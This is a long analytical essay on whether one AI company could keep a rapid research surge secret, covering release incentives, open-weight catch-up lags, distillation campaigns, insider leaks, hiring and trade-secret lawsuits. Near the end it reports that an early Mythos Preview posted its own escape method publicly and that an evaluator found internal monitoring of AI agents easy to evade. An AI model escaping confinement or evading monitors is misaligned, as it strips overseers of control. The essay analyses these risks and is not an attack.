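To quantify the second reason, one participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries, ten times its cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid nearly seven times what it cost to serve them. On those figures, research is the better use of a chip, but not by a wide margin. The return on research would also fall as more AI researchers waited on the same experiments, so a company that divided its chips sensibly would probably keep serving some customers until well into a surge.

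The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the leading company will have less and less reason to release its models, because the drawbacks of release will grow while the benefits shrink. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) therefore argued for a rule that would make companies release a model before using it to build the next one.

Releasing a model takes a lot of staff time. A company has to build classifiers that block dangerous requests, design the product, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model in skills such as designing slides, which contribute nothing to AI research. Patel expects a company racing through an intelligence explosion to resent every week that its staff spend on this work.

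Delay also matters more when progress is fast. If research runs at twice its earlier pace, a 15-week wait, as with Mythos Preview, leaves the public behind by what would once have been 30 weeks of progress. At ten times the earlier pace, the same wait would leave them behind by almost three years of progress at the old rate.

A lab might also keep a model private to avoid a backlash. Patel thinks AI is a year or two from doing some office jobs from start to finish. If each new model put another group of people out of work, the public or the government might punish the company that released it but leave alone a company that used the same model privately. In June, the US government had already reacted to a release by placing two weeks of export controls on Anthropic's strongest models.

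Selling a model also exposes it to distillation and gives rivals the same help with their research. Before any of the 2026 cases, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) warned about giving rivals this help. It also noted that Google's engineers already used a coding assistant that was trained on Google's own data and that the company did not sell.

On the benefit side, Patel argued that a company would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling somewhat more of today's AI. He took his figures from a leaked letter by Situational Awareness, an AI investment fund. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes the passage. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. The fund also estimates that over 70% of Anthropic's compute goes to training,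 experiments and the company's own use of Claude, which fits the company's accounts.

If the letter is right, Anthropic's own use rose within a few months from less than a ninth of its customers' use to about half of it. Selling that much use at the average price customers paid would have brought in roughly $8 billion in the third quarter, though Anthropic might not have found buyers for all of it. The company was already choosing its own research over a good deal of possible revenue.

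Another claim in Patel's essay weakens his argument about the burden of release work. He maintains that a company must solve the safety problems of a public release anyway before it can trust a model to build its successor. If so, most of the safety work is an extra burden only for a company that would otherwise have skipped it. AI could also take over much of the rest, such as building interfaces and testing classifiers, which would make releases easier as research speeds up. The work of getting legal approval and negotiating with cloud partners would shrink less.

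### Why it would go on selling

The most obvious reason to sell is money. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because the labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and investors want to see revenue grow. That was a fair description of 2025. Anthropic has since raised far more than $20 billion and could cover its costs for a couple of years, so the founder's argument now applies more strongly to developers with less cash.

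A company that withholds its best model also risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't, but the risk is smaller the further ahead it is. Suppose one company has a model of strength 10 and its closest rival sells one of strength 7. The leader can sell a model of strength 8, keep nearly all its customers, and use the stronger model for research. It has to sell something better only when the rival reaches 8. In this example, the leader only has to improve the models it sells as fast as the second-best company improves its own, which in a real surge would be much slower than the leader's own progress.

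Two evenly matched companies have no such cushion. Parekh (2026) noted in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $40 per million output tokens. At equal prices, either company would probably lose business if it held back a clearly better model while the other released one. So in November 2026, both companies still had a strong incentive to sell their best models. That incentive would weaken as soon as one company pulled ahead, which is when it would matter most for confinement.

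Fame and recruitment are also weaker reasons to sell a model than they seem. A company can gain prestige from a famous proof without selling the model that found it. Keeping the model private may even help with hiring, because a mathematician who wants to use it would have to join the company.

The government could push a lab to release its best system or to withhold it. One interviewee, a researcher at a frontier company, thought that if a lab kept such a system to itself "the FBI would raid them". Others expected slower steps, such as mandatory testing or access for government agencies. A company would have to weigh the problems a release might cause against the consequences if officials discovered a system it had withheld.

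Finally, an AI company knows little about most other industries. The researcher who mentioned the FBI also thought the labs therefore had vast incentives to trade with the rest of the world instead of automating everything themselves. This is Hanson's old argument about isolated groups. It is strongest where a model needs local knowledge to be useful and weakest in AI research, which the company already knows better than its customers do.

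### Selling something less than the best model

A company can keep its strongest model private and still earn money in several ways. The most common is to sell weaker versions, such as cheap models distilled from a large private one. Anthropic did something similar when it sold Fable 5 to everyone and kept Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. Patel suggested that public models could refuse to do advanced AI research. A company could then sell them for almost every other use without giving rivals the ability that feeds a surge.

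Holding back its best model only partly protects a company's lead. Rivals can still distil whatever the company sells, and they may learn a good deal from a weaker model with strong general reasoning. The company would also have to keep the public version only modestly better than the competition, which takes discipline when customers are asking for more.

A lab could also sell finished results. Mills reported that some people see keeping frontier intelligence inside the top companies as a solution, with outsiders getting access through products for business, science and mathematics. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) compares this with how the two companies first deployed their most capable models. Someone who buys a proof, a drug candidate or repaired software gets the answer but cannot query the model, so rivals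 get very little to train on.

Nobody has shown that a lab can cover its costs by selling its models' finished results instead of access to the models. OpenAI gave its mathematical results away, and few buyers want theorems. More valuable results, such as new drugs, need years of trials before anyone pays much for them. Software would sell faster, but customers would have to hand over their code and trust the company to work on it.

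The last option is to serve a few rich customers. Parekh describes a research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. The run would cost about $1,250 at the public price of $40 per million tokens, or about $3,900 at the $125 that Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview. That is cheap for a bank or a drug company, which could pay much more if the model found something useful.

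Replacing a whole company's income this way would be hard. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, equal to about 4.4 million such runs at the Mythos Preview price. Divided among 200 organisations, roughly the number that had that model by June, that is nearly 240 runs a day each. If each made only one run a day, Anthropic would have to charge around $900,000 per run. A small group of customers could plausibly fill part of the gap left by withholding the best model, while older models brought in the rest. Those customers would also have to sign confidentiality agreements, and the company could watch closely for attempts at distillation.

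### Advertising a model that nobody can buy

In the autumn of 2026, companies' boasting spread news of their unreleased models and little else. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had expected it to spread AI abilities, because companies like to show off what they have built. Rivals learned from OpenAI's mathematics release what an unreleased model could do, roughly how often it succeeded and how much compute it needed. OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning. A competitor could train on those and on the 722 manuscripts, but they provide far less training data than it could collect from a model on sale.

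Mathematics is well suited to this kind of display because anyone with the skill can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. The company can show how capable its model is without releasing it. It would be much less willing to publicize a better way of training models, since publishing the evidence would reveal the method. Outsiders therefore hear least about a model's ability to improve AI training, which is the ability that drives an intelligence explosion.

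Even without access to Anthropic, rivals and governments could take the dates of its work on the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of fast progress. In August the company did not expect the techniques behind Claude's partial result to lead to a proof, and 14 weeks later Alpöge and Claude had one. OpenAI gave a similar clue on 3 November, when it published the results of an engineering design test. A "newer internal model" scored 0.875, against 0.594 for GPT-6 Astra, the best model OpenAI had on sale. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the scores in *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026), and added that some developers had seen the name GPT-6.2 Astra in their usage records since 31 October, before OpenAI had announced it.

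Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, regards warnings about dangerous models as advertising too. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he compared Anthropic's conduct with OpenAI's in 2019, when it called its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. Several of the people behind that announcement, including Amodei, later founded Anthropic. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 nine months later, and Anthropic sold a model of the Mythos class within weeks of saying that nobody had adequate safeguards. Marcus is right that "too dangerous to release" has so far meant a delay of months. But Anthropic did not invent the dangers of Mythos Preview, since the UK's AI Security Institute confirmed the model's hacking ability in its own tests. The people who spoke to Axios were also mostly criticising their employers, so that report is unlikely to have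 been part of a publicity campaign.

A company that advertises its results can still choose which ones to announce, and when. Alpöge asked before announcing the proof, and investors bought shares in Anthropic's offering before the public knew about the proof. METR had a stronger position than an employee, because its agreement let it disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, but not what the evidence was.

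## From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro: how quickly rivals have caught up

A company that keeps its best model to itself cannot stop its rivals from building one as good. Rivals have matched the leaders many times since 2023, usually within months. In the best-known case, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and set off a sharp fall in American technology shares. R1 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had released the first such model only four months earlier.

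### Measuring a lag

To measure a lag, researchers find the first day on which a leading model scored as high as the follower on a set of tests, then count the time from that day to the follower's release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method to compare open-weight models with the best closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the weights private. The scores come from an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale.

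Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out.

Those 93 days measure how old the best open-weight ability is, not how long open-weight developers will need to match Claude Fable 5.2, which led the closed models on 3 December with a score of 368.

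| Open-weight model | Weights published | First closed model at its level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | GPT-4o | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1-preview | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

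Raschka names the closed models for the last two rows, and the dates identify the others. The lags range from about two to six months, with no steady trend. Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot, yet Ergo's lag was almost three times that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so more compute doesn't by itself let a company catch up quickly.

### Why the estimates disagree

Other estimates from 2026 run from four months to nine, largely because researchers are measuring different things.

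The choice of tests has the biggest effect on how large the gap appears. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. The model was level with American models about two months old in DeepSeek's own results, but about eight months behind in CAISI's. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included two that developers could not have trained on. On a well-known public test of software repair, V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On a private test that involves rewriting a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI later found the same pattern with GLM-5.2.

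Kimi K3 had a similar reception in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, and that K3 then beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one ranking of front-end coding. Of the 35 tests Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But when UK AISI and CAISI ran K3 on The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

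The lag also varies by ability. On cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind. In October Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that its July estimate of four to seven months combined two estimates, four months on short exercises that test one skill and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured a longer lag, 6 to 10 months, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

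Lags therefore seem to be longer on long tasks, and AI research consists mostly of long tasks. Mantell and Stewart also describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 jobs from its own work, such as drafting a short research report and designing a study. None of the models did the work reliably well enough. The best closed models did well on coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those. Open-weight models are probably further behind on the abilities that would drive an intelligence explosion than Raschka's figures suggest.

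Some of the disagreement comes from statistical method. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models on general ability at four months for January to May 2026. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. Requiring a strictly higher score would raise the average to six months.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, some of which are closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the gap might reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

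An average catch-up time may hide a cycle. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a leading company jumps ahead with a new advance, such as reasoning, and other labs then work out what it did and close the gap. They divide the history of language models into three eras. In each new era, open-weight developers took about half as long as before to match that era's first closed model. This trend rests on only two halvings, and a company that matches an era's first model may still be well behind the current leader.

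### The smaller gaps among American companies

The leading American companies are much closer together. On Epoch AI's general index in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. The top score rose by about a point a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and has risen faster since. A three-point gap therefore put Google at most about three months behind, and probably one or two.

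Epoch AI's data for the spring look much the same. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model on 5 February 2026, scoring 155 and 156 respectively. Google reached 157 two weeks later, and Meta reached 155 in early April, about two months after Anthropic and OpenAI. The margins of error are wider than most of these differences, so the order of the first three companies could be due to chance.

These gaps matter more than the lag of open-weight models for whether a surge would stay confined to one company. The main threat to that company's lead would come from rivals with similar compute, which are a month or two behind.

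### What followers learn without seeing the model

Some of the knowledge needed to catch up is public. DeepSeek described how it trained R1, so any company could start from its recipe. Rivals can sometimes catch up even when little information is available. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release.

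Rivals also benefit just from learning that something can be done, and that news has proved the hardest part of a surge to contain. Epoch AI compares this with the four-minute mile, which more runners seriously attempted after one had succeeded. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used to train o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

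Researchers take methods with them when they move between leading companies and their rivals. The companies with the most compute can also pay the most. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

A company trying to catch up still needs its own chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Those two spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they still had to pay for research, whatever they learned from the leaders. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for having a tenth of the compute, because the leaders copy the followers' ideas too. Distillation, by contrast, helps the company with the weaker model more.

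### The distillation campaigns

In the strict technical sense of distillation, the student model learns from both the stronger model's answers and the probability that model assigned to each alternative word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that customers who use a model over the internet don't receive those probabilities, so they have to train the student on the text alone.

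Rivals can often collect enough of a model's output to distil it, which means training another model on that output. Epoch AI reports that researchers can distil R1 with about four billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Much smaller models trained this way lose more of the ability. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 72%, a distilled version with 32 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%.

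In February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that Chinese companies were distilling their models on a large scale, against their terms of use, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's staff had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic published the most detail, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It does not sell Claude in China, and said that the companies got access through resellers who run thousands of fraudulent accounts.

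Anthropic made two further accusations against Alibaba, first in a letter to US lawmakers and then in a September report, which the American radio station WDEZ covered.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | |
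| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the totals may count some exchanges twice. The volume still grew enormously within a few months, even though Anthropic was by then looking for distillation. Distillers can also react quickly to new models. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

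The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. Their report *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six Chinese developers and calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3.

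The agencies list the Claude models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and another model, V3, but all of those Claude models came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they can only have contributed to later versions. The agencies' claim about Kimi K3 is possible, but Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only near the end of training. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, with a two-week interruption, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot must have finished most of the training of such a large model before Fable 5 went on sale.

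### How much distillation explains

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) disputes the agencies' view. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, argues that other models' answers mostly help a new model get started, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason this way without examples from another model, though less efficiently. Beren adds that American labs pay human experts billions of dollars for the same kind of starting material, and that Chinese labs could do so too, but copying from a model is cheaper.

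Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that distillers sometimes want Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. If so, a follower can use a stronger model even in the stage that Beren considers decisive, which weakens the distinction between the two stages.

The numbers don't show that distillation determines which company has the best model. DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February, yet CAISI found in May that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies, since OpenAI also complained.

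Epoch AI guesses, from limited evidence, that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, enough to close much of a tenfold compute gap but probably not all of it. This middle position fits the cases better than either extreme because it is consistent with both Moonshot's short lags, despite having much less compute than its American rivals, and CAISI's finding that V4 Pro did worse on tests its developer could not prepare for.

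### What the lags imply for a confined surge

These studies measure every lag from the day customers could use the leader's model, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days, but Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, for 15 weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. If Mythos Preview would have scored as high, Ergo was 280 days behind what Anthropic had in house. Amazon will also have had Ergo before publishing it, so the gap between the two companies' internal models was somewhat shorter.

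If a surge stayed inside one company, rivals would also be unable to train their own models on the leading model's answers, a practice called distillation, because nobody outside could use that model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions only one distillation case that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

How much this would slow rivals is also disputed. The newsletter Interconnect said that delaying or restricting the release of models like Mythos would "not really" change how Chinese labs catch up. It expected a temporary setback, worst for independent labs, which have less data of their own than the large technology companies. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* adds that strong open-weight models can serve as teachers, so a developer may not need Claude or GPT.

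But an open-weight teacher is months behind. It can help a follower reach the public frontier with less compute, but offers much less help beyond it, where the private model would be. As a rough upper limit, if distillation cuts a follower's compute needs to a third and the follower's compute triples every year, going without distillation would delay it by about a year.

Chips would hold followers back more in a surge than they do now. A company with ten times the compute can run ten times as many copies of an AI researcher. Epoch AI expects this could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stays the same. Chinese developers also face export controls on chips, and Anthropic argues that a shortage of chips limits how much they can distil.

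These obstacles would do little to stop OpenAI, Google or Anthropic from following one another. They have comparable compute, hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so even without copying anything they could arrive within a month or two of each other at the point where AI speeds up research. Amodei said in September that this speedup was already beginning across the industry. Each rival that got there independently would shorten the leader's time alone, even if the leader kept its methods secret.

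The best test so far came in April 2026, when AISI saw two of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had measured, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. OpenAI could not have distilled Mythos Preview before it trained GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview about eight weeks after Anthropic's staff received it. Neither company then had AI doing most of its research. If one had reached that stage first, it would have made much more progress in the same eight weeks.

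## Staff who talk and staff who leave

OpenAI or Google could match a leader through their own research, but the leader's staff could save them much of that work. So far, employees who talk to outsiders have mostly spread news of what their company has. Employees who leave for another company can take their former employer's methods with them.

### What insiders tell outsiders

Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills about unreleased models in November 2026 feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were. In August a source had already described "a lot of real concern" among researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

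A competitor could do little with what these people said. Both companies had already publicized the mathematics their unreleased models produced, so the leak mainly revealed that staff were alarmed.

Employees had been quieter in the spring, when a misconfigured website, not a member of staff, exposed Mythos Preview.

In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck guesses that working at a frontier company would give him as much information useful for safety as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The median guess among company staff he asked was similar. He is well connected, so most outsiders would be further behind. Researchers he knows through safety work usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others sometimes let slip what seem to be important secrets. He also often hears gossip about one company from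 friends at another.

Gossip about OpenAI's first reasoning model revealed the project's name early, but apparently not its method. News reports in November 2023 named a project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems, and said that some staff had warned the board about it. Outsiders argued for months over whether it mattered. OpenAI released the model as o1 ten months later, in September 2024. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew the method.

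Buck expects the gossip to stop if one company pulls far ahead, which is when it would matter most. If progress ran at ten times the usual pace, a 2.5-month delay would leave outsiders about two years of ordinary progress behind.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Some outsiders now get access much like an employee's. In the spring of 2026 METR studied how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI used unreleased models internally. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster, reports that METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic, looking for weaknesses that a misbehaving Claude could exploit. METR wants to repeat the exercise every six months, even for models that a company never releases.

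An evaluator in Rein's position would probably notice a surge, but how much the public hears depends on the terms of access. METR did not say in its May report whether Mythos Preview was among the models it tested. In the autumn, Anthropic let METR report the company's speedup but not publish the best evidence for it.

These visits are also infrequent, and much of a fast surge could happen in the six months between two of them. Because they are voluntary, a company could turn the evaluators away, though one that had let them in before would attract attention by refusing.

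### Why know-how is hard to lock up

The RAND research organisation's report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains why algorithmic insights are harder to guard than model weights. A company can keep weights on a few secure servers, but its staff carry its insights wherever they go.

Many insights are also short. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea as valuable as the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could leak in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A complicated training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, so a company could guard its largest files and still lose its most valuable ideas.

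AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not realise that a detail is secret. A skilled questioner at a conference can draw it out of them without their noticing. The experts rated former employees as a risk that even the least capable adversaries could exploit.

Stolen weights give a rival one working model immediately, while an insight can improve every model it trains afterwards, provided the rival has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. On that trend, a rival that learned a year's worth of private insights could get the same results with about a third of the compute. OpenAI, Google and Meta could use such a gain at once, while a small company might do better to sell what it had learned.

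The RAND report describes five levels of protection. Basic measures cost little, and staff start to notice the restrictions at the third level, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal insiders. The fourth adds strict rules on foreign travel and makes staff report their relationships. At the fifth, staff might live on site, and nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several projects, so adopting these rules would slow a company's research.

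### Hiring between the labs

In the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed, Meta tried to catch up with the leading AI companies by hiring. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 June, Mark Zuckerberg named 11 recruits, including seven from OpenAI, several of whom had worked on its reasoning models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that such sums were only for a few leadership roles.

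Some recruits left within weeks, including at least two who went back to OpenAI. Meta still recovered quickly. In early April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg's announcement, it had a model about two months behind Anthropic and OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. Meta also had enormous compute, so the recruits' knowledge explains only part of the recovery.

The best-known retention figures date from just before this drive. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits stayed at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At those rates, Anthropic would lose about one recruit in ten each year and OpenAI nearly one in five, though many of them would not join a direct rival. A surge could raise or lower these rates, since some people would stay to see it through or to keep their shares, and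 others might leave out of fear.

California law makes it easy to change employers because it voids most non-compete agreements, which stop people from working for a competitor after they leave. Many other places also let an employer argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. California's courts reject that argument because accepting it would in effect restore non-competes, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. Britain gives employers more room to restrict departing staff. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind paid some departing UK staff not to work for up to a year.

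Even a short gap between jobs would matter in a surge. If algorithms improve at the usual rate, someone who takes three months to start at a rival brings methods that need about 30% more compute than the leader's newest ones. If algorithms improve ten times faster, those methods need about 16 times as much compute. The rival would still gain a lot, because the recruit would bring everything they knew on the day they left. AI might also help the rival adopt those methods sooner, because the recruit could explain them to thousands of AI engineers at once.

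### xAI's lawsuits

A company can still sue people who take its files. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, Li was one of about 20 initial engineers and had access to all of xAI's technology. xAI alleged that he copied confidential material to his personal storage on 25 July, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) adds that he had just sold about $7 million of xAI shares. Li has denied wrongdoing.

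On 2 September a federal judge temporarily barred Li from taking a job at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its information, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. The court acted within a week of the lawsuit, but 39 days after the alleged copying.

xAI then sued OpenAI itself, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and let xAI try again. On 15 June she dismissed it for good, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI had not shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so. xAI had relied on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, but Lin held that asking candidates about their past work is routine. xAI's separate case against Li was still going on in June.

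xAI's success against Li had weakened its case against OpenAI. Because Li never started work there, xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used anything he took.

If the case had gone further, xAI would have needed to prove that use. Beck Reed Riden thinks this would have been harder still, since even a model's developers can't fully trace which input produced which ability. Courts sometimes infer copying when a competitor develops a technology unusually fast. In 2019 a judge ruled against AllRide, a self-driving company that showed advanced abilities ten weeks after an employee left its competitor WeRide, because an expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time. That inference would be much weaker in a surge, because a company whose AI systems did most of its research could plausibly say that those systems had made the same advance in ten weeks.

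AI companies also face trade secret claims from outside their field. Apple has accused OpenAI of using confidential information from former Apple employees to speed up its consumer hardware business, according to Law360's *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight*. Apple later said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reported.

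### Would a workforce of AIs keep the secret?

The 2025 forum post on secret intelligence explosions argued that most of these problems would shrink once AI systems did the research. It described an imaginary secret military project in North Korea, where researchers can't leave for years, leaders monitor every conversation, and interrogators look for traitors. Most employers could never treat people this way, and doing so would badly slow the work. A company could easily impose similar controls on AI workers, which can't go home. It can record everything they write and erase what they remember.

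A few scientists could then direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move its other researchers to unrelated teams, since a wave of departures would look suspicious. It could use AI to watch staff computers and keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive projects. It could also keep teams apart by giving each person an AI assistant that draws on restricted information without showing it to them.

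No company had reached that point by the autumn of 2026. Claude still did none of Anthropic's research with full autonomy, so many people had to know about the work.

AI workers can also leak secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may reveal one team's secrets to another, a weakness in the assistants the forum post proposed. An early version of Mythos Preview posted details of its own escape method on public websites. Rein found Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents easy to get around, although he expected it to catch a persistently misbehaving model within days or at most weeks. A company would need better monitoring than this before it could trust AI workers with its secrets.

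The few people left would also know the most. If xAI's allegations are true, a single early engineer could take a copy of almost everything the company had built. Senior researchers get the best offers from rivals, and they know enough to rebuild a method from memory. But a company could afford to pay 20 people almost anything to stay, which it couldn't do for 2,000.

Former staff could learn something even if nobody spoke to them. They know how often the company usually publishes, releases models and hires, and they would notice if old colleagues stopped answering. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. A careful company could avoid giving such a sign by continuing to publish minor papers and release modest products.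 Even if rivals noticed a silence, they would learn only that something was happening, not how to match it.

### What one whistleblower could prove

A small team also leaves fewer people to confirm a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone who knows about a surge has a 1 in 200 chance of talking to a reporter in a given year. If 2,000 people know, about ten will talk. If 50 know, there is about a 22% chance that anyone will and a 3% chance that two or more will. Real leaks come in clusters, because one alarming event can push many people to speak at once. Even so, a reporter with more than two dozen sources is much easier to believe than one with a single source.

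The forum post's author expected the public to dismiss a lone employee who said an intelligence explosion had begun, because people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. One commenter added that a company could exploit this by spreading false leaks until nobody believed the real one. Another thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of a model doing research on its own or a large volume of internal messages. Collecting it would probably break a confidentiality agreement, and the company's monitoring for theft would also catch the whistleblower.

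US law gives such a person limited help. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger to the public, but only those whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the authorities or inside the company, not to the press. An employee of a listed company could also tell the SEC that the company had misled investors about a surge, and a confidentiality agreement could not lawfully prevent that. But the SEC usually investigates in private and can take years, so the public might hear nothing until the surge was over. An evaluator already inside the company could check the claim much sooner, and could publish the answer if the company's terms allowed it.

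## Why signs of a surge would draw in foreign intelligence services

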